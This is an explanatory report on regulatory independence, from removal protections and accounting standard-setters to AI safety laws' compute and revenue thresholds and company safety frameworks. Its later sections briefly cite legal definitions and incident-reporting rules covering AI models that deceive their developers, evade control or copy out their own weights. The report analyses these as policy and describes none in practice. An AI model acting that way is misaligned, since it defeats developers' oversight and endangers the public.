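### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The SEC can remove all the PCAOB's members at will because of a 2010 Supreme Court ruling. Congress had originally allowed it to remove them only for good cause, and SEC commissioners were thought to have similar protection from the President. The Court held that the two layers of protection together were unconstitutional and struck down the PCAOB members' protection. In 2026 it addressed commissioners' protection from removal by the President.

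In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition regulator. He accused her of no misconduct, although the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this limit was unconstitutional.

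The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one President, that officials who use part of that power do so on his behalf, and that he can answer for them only if he can remove them. A 1935 decision, *Humphrey's Executor*, had exempted the FTC on the theory that its work was closer to a court's or a legislature's. The commission writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. The majority considered all of these executive functions and overruled what remained of the 1935 decision.

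Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the ruling unsettled more than a century of law. She noted that the Constitution has no provision on removal and asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

That exception came from *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, in which five justices upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors, whom the President may remove only for cause and after notice and a hearing. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority relied on history. The first Congress had founded a national bank whose directors answered to private shareholders, and the Court treated the Federal Reserve as that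 bank's successor. An accounting or technology regulator could hardly claim a similar history.

The Court did not rule on the SEC, but the SEC also writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. The law that created it has never explicitly limited the removal of commissioners, though lawyers had assumed a limit. Arnold & Porter's *The End of For-Cause Removal* (2026) reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but warned that the President could now in effect exercise all the powers of such agencies, citing the SEC's rulemaking as an example. The law firm Sidley, in its *Regulatory Litigation Update* (2026), expects all commissioners to change with each administration.

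The ruling had little immediate effect on the SEC. Cooley's *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Authority Over Independent Federal Agencies* (2026) pointed out that the agency already had three Republican commissioners and no Democrats, so the President had little reason to dismiss anyone. By law, no more than three of the five commissioners may belong to one party, but a President does not have to fill the other seats.

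The President still cannot directly dismiss members of the FASB, because a private foundation appoints them, but he can dismiss the SEC commissioners who decide whether companies must follow its standards. Presidents could already demote an SEC chairman to ordinary commissioner. Now a chairman who defends a future FASB rule against White House opposition, as firmly as William Donaldson defended option expensing, may lose his seat on the commission.

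The majority, however, warned that agencies free of the President often end up in "increased subservience to congressional direction". The stock option fight lends this some support, because Levitt gave his advice in 1994 out of fear of Congress. A commission with the President's firm support might have resisted the Senate. But Presidents have interests in accounting too. In the dispute over the investment tax credit, the administration wanted companies to report higher profits just as much as the companies did.

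Congress could still limit what a commission may do, even if it can no longer protect the commissioners from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules and supermajority votes. A law might, for instance, require four of the SEC's five commissioners to agree before the SEC could reject a FASB standard. One party could not then reject a standard alone, although vacancies could leave the SEC unable to act. Sidley thinks Congress can probably still protect members of boards that only investigate and publish reports. Such a board would need someone else to enforce its findings.

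### When the head goes and the method stays

On 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official US figures on jobs and prices. That morning the bureau had reported that employers added 73,000 jobs in July, and it had lowered its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump called the figures rigged but offered no evidence.

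McEntarfer had a four-year term but no legal protection from dismissal, so her dismissal did not depend on *Slaughter*. The bureau's procedures limited the damage. Career staff compile the figures from surveys using a published method and timetable, and the commissioner sees them only when they are nearly ready for release. Revisions are routine because some employers answer late. A new commissioner cannot order a better number without many people noticing.

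Fixed methods protect a standard-setter less, because its job is to change the method. They would not protect the bureau for long either if a commissioner set out to redesign its surveys. A warning can also influence officials without anyone giving an order. The next head of the bureau and anyone deciding whether to apply for the post know what may follow a bad jobs report.

### Due process and the people consulted

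Public drafts, open meetings and a written record are supposed to prevent private deals. They did so only partly during the financial crisis, when the IASB skipped consultation and the FASB rushed it. Both boards used exceptions that their own procedures or trustees allowed. The IASB's current handbook no longer allows the exception the board used in 2008.

Published reasons have held up better under pressure. They did not stop either board from retreating, but they made it difficult to present a retreat as a change of mind. The FASB's 1995 standard and the 2009 dissents both recorded the case against retreating, and supporters of expensing stock options could cite the board's own words when they reopened the question.

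Due process also depends on the board hearing from the right people. The FASB has a large network of advisory groups for investors, private companies, auditors, academics and others. A senior accountant interviewed for *Early Warning System—or Echo Chamber?* (Lugo 2026) complained that the board tends to "recycle members" from one group to another. The accountant said that practically every committee except the private-company council includes all four of the largest audit firms, whose representatives tend to think alike and make up a substantial block. Many other advisers used to work for the SEC.

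The accountant also complained that staff consult people about the practical difficulties of a draft and then leave them to work out from the final standard whether anyone listened. Some staff are on loan from accounting firms, and the accountant guessed that they may want to finish a project before they go back.

An investor whom Lugo interviewed had nearly the opposite complaint. The investor thought that companies and auditors attend every meeting and exaggerate their costs, while the benefits to investors are hard to count and have few advocates. The investor also feared that the advisory groups could create "a false sense of consensus". Two anonymous critics are weak evidence, and the FASB declined to comment, but both critics described the same gap in the procedure. The board must explain its decision to the public, but it doesn't have to show the people it consulted what it did with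 their advice.

### Looking back at a rule

Both boards now review important standards some years after they take effect. In principle, this weakens the common tactic of predicting disaster, because someone will eventually check the prediction. The reviews also give the losing side another chance to argue its case, which may make it easier for them to accept a rule at the start.

The FASB's review of its lease standard shows how hard the checking can be. The board acknowledged that it had not fully weighed the cost of implementing the standard, partly because many companies had said they would manage with their existing systems. But many had to find all their leases, extract the terms and build new records and controls. Lugo's investor, however, was "a bit shocked" at the suggestion that anyone had underestimated the costs, and remembered prominent warnings that the change would be catastrophic.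 Both accounts may be accurate, because companies can warn of catastrophe in general and still give the board a low estimate for their own software.

A review can also leave a rule unchanged, as happened with goodwill. After the boards abolished the yearly charge, in 2001 in the United States and in 2005 internationally, companies complained about the cost of testing whether goodwill had lost value. *The Complex, Contentious, and Changing Nature of Financial Reporting Standards* (Eccles and Soonawalla, 2022) describes how the boards returned to the question almost 20 years later. The FASB tentatively decided in December 2020 to bring back the charge, then dropped the project in June 2022. The IASB had already leaned towards keeping its rule. The long interval at least separated the review from the merger fight that had produced the compromise.

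This protection has not necessarily produced better accounting. *Do the FASB's Standards Add Shareholder Value?* (2018), by Khan, Li, Rajgopal and Venkatachalam, examined how share prices responded to 138 standards from 1973 to 2009 and found that the average standard made no material difference to the value of the companies it affected.

Share prices are a weak test of whether the FASB's work has been worth the trouble, though a sceptic can reasonably conclude from them that much of it has not. A standard takes years to pass through drafts and meetings, so investors learn of it gradually and no single day's price change reflects its full effect. The method also compares affected companies with the rest of the market, so it misses any benefit that all companies share, such as cheaper capital because investors trust accounts in general. The share-price finding also counts against opponents'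 predictions of ruin, since a rule that threatened an industry should have lowered its share prices.

The features compare as follows.

| Feature | Pressure it blocks | What happened when tested |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time members without outside ties | Employers and their clients | Held for individual members, but opponents turned to Congress |
| Separate foundation | Payers choosing or rewarding members | Mostly held, though trustees changed the voting rule in 1990 after corporate complaints |
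| Compulsory fee | Threats to stop donating | Held in 2004; no help against Congress in 2009 or against the SEC's cuts to the PCAOB in 2026 |
| Public overseer | Appeals to legislators | Failed in 1994, held in 2004; for the PCAOB, the overseer became the source of pressure |
| Due process | Private deals and sudden changes | Gave way in the emergencies of 2008 and 2009 |
| Published reasons and dissents | Disguised retreats | Held, but exposed concessions without preventing them |
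| Review after a rule takes effect | Predictions nobody checks | Exposed an error on lease costs; changed nothing on goodwill |

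## Legislative records: how compute and revenue thresholds were set and changed

Politicians can change an AI threshold themselves by amending a bill, but they have to overrule or intimidate an accounting board to change a rule it wrote.

### Two numbers from 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The Secretary of Commerce was to replace these figures with a new set of technical conditions and keep those conditions up to date.

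No known model had reached 10^26 at the time. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, so a developer could have used almost five times as much compute without having to report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then state legislators had copied the number into their bills.

The EU's negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute in December 2023, which put GPT-4 above the threshold. The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. A month before the deal, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for such models and suggested codes of conduct instead. The compromise required some documentation for every general-purpose model and reserved the heavier duties for models with "systemic risk".

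The EU's threshold creates only a presumption. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 or learning that it will, and the Commission decides whether to accept any argument from the developer that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the size of the training data, test results and the number of business users, and a panel of scientists can alert it to such models. A company that stops a training run at 9.9 × 10^24 therefore can't be sure of avoiding the rules, whereas companies that cut their rent to just below the 90 per cent lease test could be.

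### California's first attempt

In 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a condition that training had cost more than $100 million. The first version had no cost condition, and Wiener added it during the session.

A dollar condition excludes larger training runs as computing gets cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million today and the price falls by 30 per cent a year, the same training run will cost $49 million in two years, and a model will need at least about 2 × 10^26 operations to meet both conditions. The bill would have let a new Board of Frontier Models update its scope by regulation.

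Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and much of his criticism concerned its definition. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, and that a rule based on size could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold, but its main duties apply to fewer companies than that threshold alone would cover.

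The duties had changed much more than the threshold. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire outside auditors, withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk, and be able to shut a model down. The new law mainly requires them to publish what they do. Newsom may have disliked the threshold in 2024, but that evidently didn't stop him from signing the new law once the duties were light enough.

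### What California dropped in September 2025

The new law began as Wiener's SB 53. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice, and the bill drew on their report of June 2025. On 5 September, a week before the Assembly's final vote, Wiener amended it heavily. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists 13 ways in which the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". These affected the threshold or its enforcement most directly:

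| Provision | Earlier version | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue above which full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Power to change who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Foundation models below 10^26 | Included | Excluded |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

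A company that passes the 10^26 compute threshold but earns less than $500 million still has to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish basic facts about each new model. It doesn't have to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk.

The increase in the revenue threshold to $500 million followed opposition, but the record does not show who wanted that figure. The one opposition letter that the committee reproduces suggests that large technology companies did not ask for it. In that letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to any threshold based on a developer's size. They argued that small companies can build dangerous models too, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and they quoted Newsom's experts, who had called such thresholds "generally undesirable". The trade groups' members include some of the largest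 technology companies, which would be covered at either figure and might prefer that smaller rivals were covered as well. Anthropic, which supported the bill and earned far more than $500 million, praised the exemption for smaller companies.

Wiener had plenty of votes. The Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill 37 to 0, and the Assembly committee had approved one 10 to 0. The best explanation for his concessions is probably that he needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his previous bill, though neither chamber's analysis mentions this.

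The Attorney General's power was already limited before Wiener removed it. In a letter printed in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the bill's sponsors said the Attorney General could include only "well-resourced large developers at the frontier". They presented the power as a way to follow experts' advice that thresholds should adapt over time. The letter went to senators as an argument for the amended bill, but it mistakenly cited a power the bill no longer contained. A statement from Wiener's office made the same mistake.

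California's legislators had a week to consider the change, and the Assembly committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. An accounting board that changed a definition this much would normally have to consider whether to seek public comment again.

### What New York changed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The Act originally defined a frontier model as one that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, or one distilled from such a model. Distillation means training one model, often a smaller and cheaper one, to imitate another's outputs. This version applied to developers that had spent over $5 million on a single frontier model and over $100 million on frontier models in total.

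The $5 million figure mattered only for distilled models, because an ordinary frontier model already had to cost more than $100 million. A company that spent $30 million on each of four distilled models would have met both spending tests without training a model above 10^26 operations.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers rewrite it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

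According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended New York law replaces its spending tests for developers with California's $500 million revenue threshold. It also drops the clause on distilled models, the yearly independent audit and the ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty for a first violation falls from $10 million to $1 million.

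Removing the distillation clause leaves a gap. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then uses it to train a second model using only 2 × 10^25. The original Act covered both models, but under the amended Act the second falls below the threshold, however much it learned from the first, unless the regulator counts some of the first model's computation towards the second's total.

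The record shows more clearly who was responsible for the changes in New York than in California, because New York's governor openly made changes a condition of her signature. But her stated complaint about vague duties does not explain why she wanted the threshold based on revenue instead of spending, and the record does not show who persuaded her.

### What lobbying and campaign records add

Lobbying disclosures help little with questions this narrow. American companies generally report which bills they lobbied on and how much they spent in total, but they don't have to break that total down by bill, let alone by definition. Their totals therefore have the same weakness as the banks' lobbying figures from 2009.

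Campaign spending is easier to trace to a person. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a new political fund that started with more than $100 million in commitments. In November, while Hochul was still deciding whether to sign the RAISE Act, the fund chose the bill's State Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Supporters of AI regulation have also received money. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to one such group, Public First Action.

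The spending against the Act's sponsor comes closer to Zeff's idea of political lobbying than any of the California letters, because other legislators can see that they may face the same opposition over a similar bill. But it came after both houses had passed the Act, and no public evidence links it to the $500 million figure or the distillation clause.

The federal government was also pressuring the states. In December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order may have made a light law modelled on California's look safer to Hochul, though it threatened California's law too.

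### Illinois and the bills in Congress

Illinois passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026, and its governor signed it in July. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the law uses the same 10^26 threshold as the other laws and largely the same definition of a large developer. It also requires independent audits starting in 2028, a requirement that California and New York had both dropped. Its passage in Illinois suggests that those two states dropped it partly because of circumstances in their own capitals.

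In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It also used a compute threshold of 10^26, but exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less from even the basic duties. Developers with more than $500 million would have had to hire a federally licensed verifier to check them every six months. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

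Seven weeks later they introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the US House of Representatives. It brought developers without revenue back in, since any developer above the 10^26 compute threshold would have basic duties. The middle tier requires $1 billion in spending on AI development and more than $50 million in revenue, both over the previous three years. The most demanding checks, by the licensed verifiers, would apply only to a top tier of the few companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. The sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), explains what each tier must do but gives no reasons for the new figures.

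The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on the same subjects, and its summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Congress has shown little urgency. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

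### Which companies each line catches

Four hypothetical companies show how much the choice of measure matters. The first three have each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and spent at least $150 million on the compute.

| Company | Original RAISE Act | California and amended RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with no revenue that has spent $2 billion on AI in three years | Full duties | Basic duties | Basic duties |
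| Young company with revenue of $40 million a year that has spent $1.2 billion | Full duties | Basic duties | Middle tier |
| Established company with revenue of $2 billion a year that has spent $400 million | Full duties | Full duties | Basic duties |
| Company with revenue of $200 million a year that has spent $120 million on four distilled models, all below 10^26 | Full duties | None | None |

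A revenue test's effect on start-ups matters most for safety. Investors have put billions of dollars into AI companies that have little or nothing to sell yet, and these companies can train models as powerful as those of established rivals. The test exempts them from the main duties until the year after their sales pass $500 million.

A revenue threshold also raises familiar accounting questions, such as which company counts as the seller. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a company's models through cloud platforms, which keep a quarter. If the AI company is the seller under accounting standards, it reports $600 million in revenue and records the platforms' share as a cost. If the platforms are the sellers, the AI company reports $450 million, which is below the $500 million threshold. A regulator might decide that "gross revenues" in the law means the larger figure, but a company close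 to the threshold would have good reason to dispute that.

The FRONTIER Act is written to avoid a similar problem with spending. Its definition counts money spent on AI development whether a company treats it as an immediate expense or as an asset written off over several years, so a company can't leave a tier by changing its accounting method.

### The case for the changes

Supporters of the final versions can argue, among other things, that revenue is easier to check than the cost of compute. A company that rents its chips can show the bill, but one that owns them must decide how much of the cost of chips and electricity to assign to training. As a result, two companies could train identical models and report costs on opposite sides of $100 million.

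New York's amendments also widened one part of its definition. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations now counts as a frontier model whatever it cost to train, so falling prices no longer remove models from the law as they would have under SB 1047. Smaller developers that the original Act did not cover now have some duties.

Shared definitions also save money. Cooley expects companies to be able to use largely the same compliance programme in both states, though New York has shorter deadlines for reporting incidents. A company that writes one framework instead of two could spend the savings on safety work.

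Sparing smaller firms is also a reasonable aim, since a developer with $150 million in revenue may have few staff to write and defend a detailed risk framework. In their letter, SB 53's sponsors argued that the bill required large companies to do little beyond what they already did voluntarily.

But these arguments don't explain all the changes. A $100 million revenue threshold is as clear as a $500 million one, so clarity doesn't explain the increase. Alignment explains why New York adopted California's definitions, but California had no earlier state law to align with. Concern for small firms can explain the higher threshold, but not why California removed audits for large developers or the Attorney General's power to include other companies, which was limited to well-resourced ones. Those two removals also fit poorly with the advice of Newsom's experts, who had emphasised independent evaluation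 and thresholds that adapt. The simplest explanation for them is that opponents wanted a weaker law and the sponsors wanted one that the governor would sign.

### How many models cross the lines

By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed were trained with over 10^25 FLOP. Far fewer had reached 10^26 FLOP, but that year Epoch projected that about ten models would pass that level by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Another 2025 forecast, by Iyngkaran Kumar and Sam Manning, gave 90 per cent ranges of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. Many leading developers no longer publish their training compute, so even counts of existing models depend on outside estimates.

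A count of models overstates how many companies a law affects. The American laws place most of their duties on developers, and a company with a dozen models above the threshold may need only one framework for all of them. The EU's duties attach more closely to each model, so growth in the number of models matters more there.

Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that rises with the largest training run. If a law covered only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far, they expected it to cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That would keep a regulator's workload steady, but older models would drop out of coverage as the largest runs grew, even though they would be no less dangerous than before.

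### Who may move the lines

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, more companies cross it, including some whose models are ordinary by then, which is a reason to raise it. But better training methods also let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, so the threshold may need to be lowered to keep covering dangerous models.

| Law or bill | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction |
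|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Board of Frontier Models | Up or down |
| California's SB 53 | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Up or down |
| Amended RAISE Act | Legislature; the financial regulator can recommend updates from 2028 | Up or down |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Congress, with yearly advice from a federal AI centre from 2028 | Up or down |
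| FRONTIER Act (bill) | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only |

New York's Department of Financial Services can also write rules to carry out the RAISE Act. Those rules could probably specify how developers measure revenue or compute, but a rule that replaced a number in the statute would invite a lawsuit.

The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold where it best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. But it allows the Under Secretary only to raise thresholds, not lower them. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. An Under Secretary following the bill's criteria might then want a lower threshold, but would have to ask Congress for it.

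Companies that want a higher threshold would need to persuade only this official, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints. The official would have few of the protections that accounting standard-setters have, such as appointment by a separate foundation. However, the bill requires a review at least every two years, with published reasons, so an increase would leave a record.

California will be the first state to test its arrangement. Its Department of Technology must deliver its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, after consulting academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. On its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department invites anyone to comment on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It can recommend criteria based on what models can do instead of compute or revenue. The legislature would still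 have to pass any change and the governor would have to sign it, so the companies that opposed SB 53 would have another chance to fight it.

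## Legal texts and company policies: how dangerous capabilities are defined

Compute and revenue thresholds determine which companies a frontier AI law covers. Other definitions set out what those companies must guard against and when they must tell the government that something has gone wrong. Legislators put numbers in these definitions too, but only to measure harm, and largely left companies to decide how capable a model must be before it counts as dangerous.

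### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law lists three ways this could happen. The model could give "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. It could act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

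The numbers alone don't settle the question, because they describe an event that hasn't happened. A company must first judge whether the risk of that event is "material", and the law doesn't specify whether that means a chance of one in a hundred or one in a million. A working biological weapon could easily harm more than 50 people, so a dispute about a real model would probably be about how likely that harm is and how much the model adds to the likelihood.

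Legislators also lowered the number of casualties required, a change that few companies would have lobbied for. In summer 2025 an analysis by the California State Assembly described SB 53 as covering risks of more than 100 deaths. The enacted law sets the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, so legislators widened the definition in the same session in which they dropped audits and raised the revenue threshold. New York made a similar change. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) originally defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8828* (2026) replaced that with California's definition almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the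 other two.

The federal FRONTIER Act, which the US House of Representatives received in July 2026, keeps the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion but replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available", adds cyber weapons to the list, and excludes falls in share value from property damage. It also restores the words "single incident", which the Future of Privacy Forum had found missing from the sponsors' June draft. If a model stole $10 million from each of 200 companies, the $2 billion total could have counted under the June draft, but under the July bill it counts only if the thefts are one incident.

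An amendment drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June covers, among other risks, the possibility that AI could "substantially facilitate" the development or use of a weapon. It does not tie that phrase to a number of deaths.

### When a company must report an incident

The state laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers harm caused when a catastrophic risk materializes. It also covers a model deceiving its developer outside a test, if the deception shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury.

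New York's original definition had no such condition. It made theft of the weights or a critical failure of the developer's controls reportable if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. The FRONTIER Act requires neither injury nor evidence of higher risk for theft or loss of control to be reportable. Companies that sign the European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) promise to report within deadlines that depend on the type of harm.

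| Event | Original RAISE Act | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt | Report if it shows a higher risk of critical harm | No report | Report | Report within 5 days |
| A model escapes its developer's control and nobody is hurt | Report if it shows a higher risk of critical harm | Report only if it deceived the developer and showed a higher catastrophic risk | Report | Report within 5 days if it copied out its own weights |
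| A user dies after following a model's medical advice | No report | No report | No report | Report within 10 days |

New York's amendments therefore widened one definition and narrowed another. The narrowing probably matters more, because a company is much more likely to have its weights stolen than to contribute to an attack on 50 people. Also, a government that hears of a theft only after someone is hurt can't prevent the injury.

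The FRONTIER Act could produce the opposite problem. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, interprets "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment. If regulators adopted this reading, they might receive many reports of minor escapes and struggle to spot the serious ones.

### How the EU's list shrank to four risks

The EU's AI Act defines a "systemic risk" as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act does not specify a number of deaths or an amount of damage.

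The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code that turns this definition into a list. Work on the safety chapter took nine months, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents*. Signing the code is voluntary but gives companies a recognised way to comply with the Act.

The first draft, from November 2024, listed six kinds of systemic risk, including large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research. *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the first draft also named large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk. The second dropped the word "disinformation" but kept large-scale manipulation that endangers democratic values, such as interference in elections. Both drafts included discrimination, but the third, in March 2025, moved it and risks to democratic processes to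 a list "for potential consideration". Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reported that only four risks remained compulsory: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

The people who had negotiated the Act objected. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, told the responsible Commission vice-president that making these risks voluntary "was never the intention" of their agreement. The signatories came from several parties and included the Spanish minister who had represented the member states. Civil society groups supported them in a *Joint Letter* (2025), warning that companies would now select risks instead of investigating them. The groups also raised concerns about child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

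The dispute was over how to read the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities". The drafters seem to have reasoned that discrimination isn't specific to advanced models, since a small, old model that sorts job applications can discriminate as badly as the newest one. CDT, a digital rights group, called this reading too narrow in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) and pointed out that the Act's explanatory text names harmful bias and discrimination.

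The negotiators' more careful argument was that the drafters had confused which models the rules cover with which risks their developers must then assess. In their view, capability helps determine whether a model is covered, but a company whose model is covered must assess every risk to fundamental rights. The explanatory text supports the negotiators, but the drafters' interpretation fits the definition's opening words better. The legislators had left the drafters to interpret an ambiguous definition.

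The final code of July 2025 was a compromise. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must always assess the four specified risks and are also expected to identify others, including risks to fundamental rights. Companies are therefore again expected to consider the subjects that the third draft had made optional, but each company decides whether they amount to a systemic risk for its own model.

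The record shows who wanted the longer list but not who wanted the shorter one. Meyer reported that American AI companies had increased their lobbying against parts of the Act, and Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, suspected pressure from the Trump administration. Neither is direct evidence of what influenced the drafters. The best-documented pressure came from the negotiators, who urged the Commission to reject the code if it didn't reflect their view of the Act. That demand arguably meets Zeff's test of threats or outside power, although the negotiators wanted a stricter rule and accounting lobbyists usually wanted a looser one.

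### The companies' own levels

California requires every large developer to define the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and to publish and follow its framework. The three best-known company policies describe their lower level for biological weapons as follows.

| Policy | Who gets the help | How much help | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | The model can "significantly help" | Create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
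| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025), "High" level | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools of 2021 | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025), "CBRN uplift 1" | People or groups with low to medium resources | "Uplift" in scenarios the company has chosen | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

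None of these levels puts a number on the amount of help. OpenAI does define the "severe harm" it wants to prevent as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under California's law but would not meet OpenAI's definition.

### What the companies changed

The 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework cut its four risk levels to two and stopped tracking persuasion, which the 2023 version had covered alongside cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and autonomy. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and its rules for how models behave. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, accused it of quietly reducing its commitments, because the new framework no longer required it to test fine-tuned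 versions of every model. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a level for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI's revision.

In May 2025, Anthropic made a small change to its next level of security, narrowing the group of insiders from whom that level had to protect model weights. About a week later, it announced that it had applied that level to its new model, Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, complained that Anthropic had weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. The excluded insiders were hard to defend against, so the old requirement may have been unrealistic. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a rule because it was unrealistic or because it was inconvenient.

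All three companies have also made some commitments depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly say that it is making the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind says that whether it adopts its own measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. A footnote in Anthropic's earlier policy allowed for something similar.

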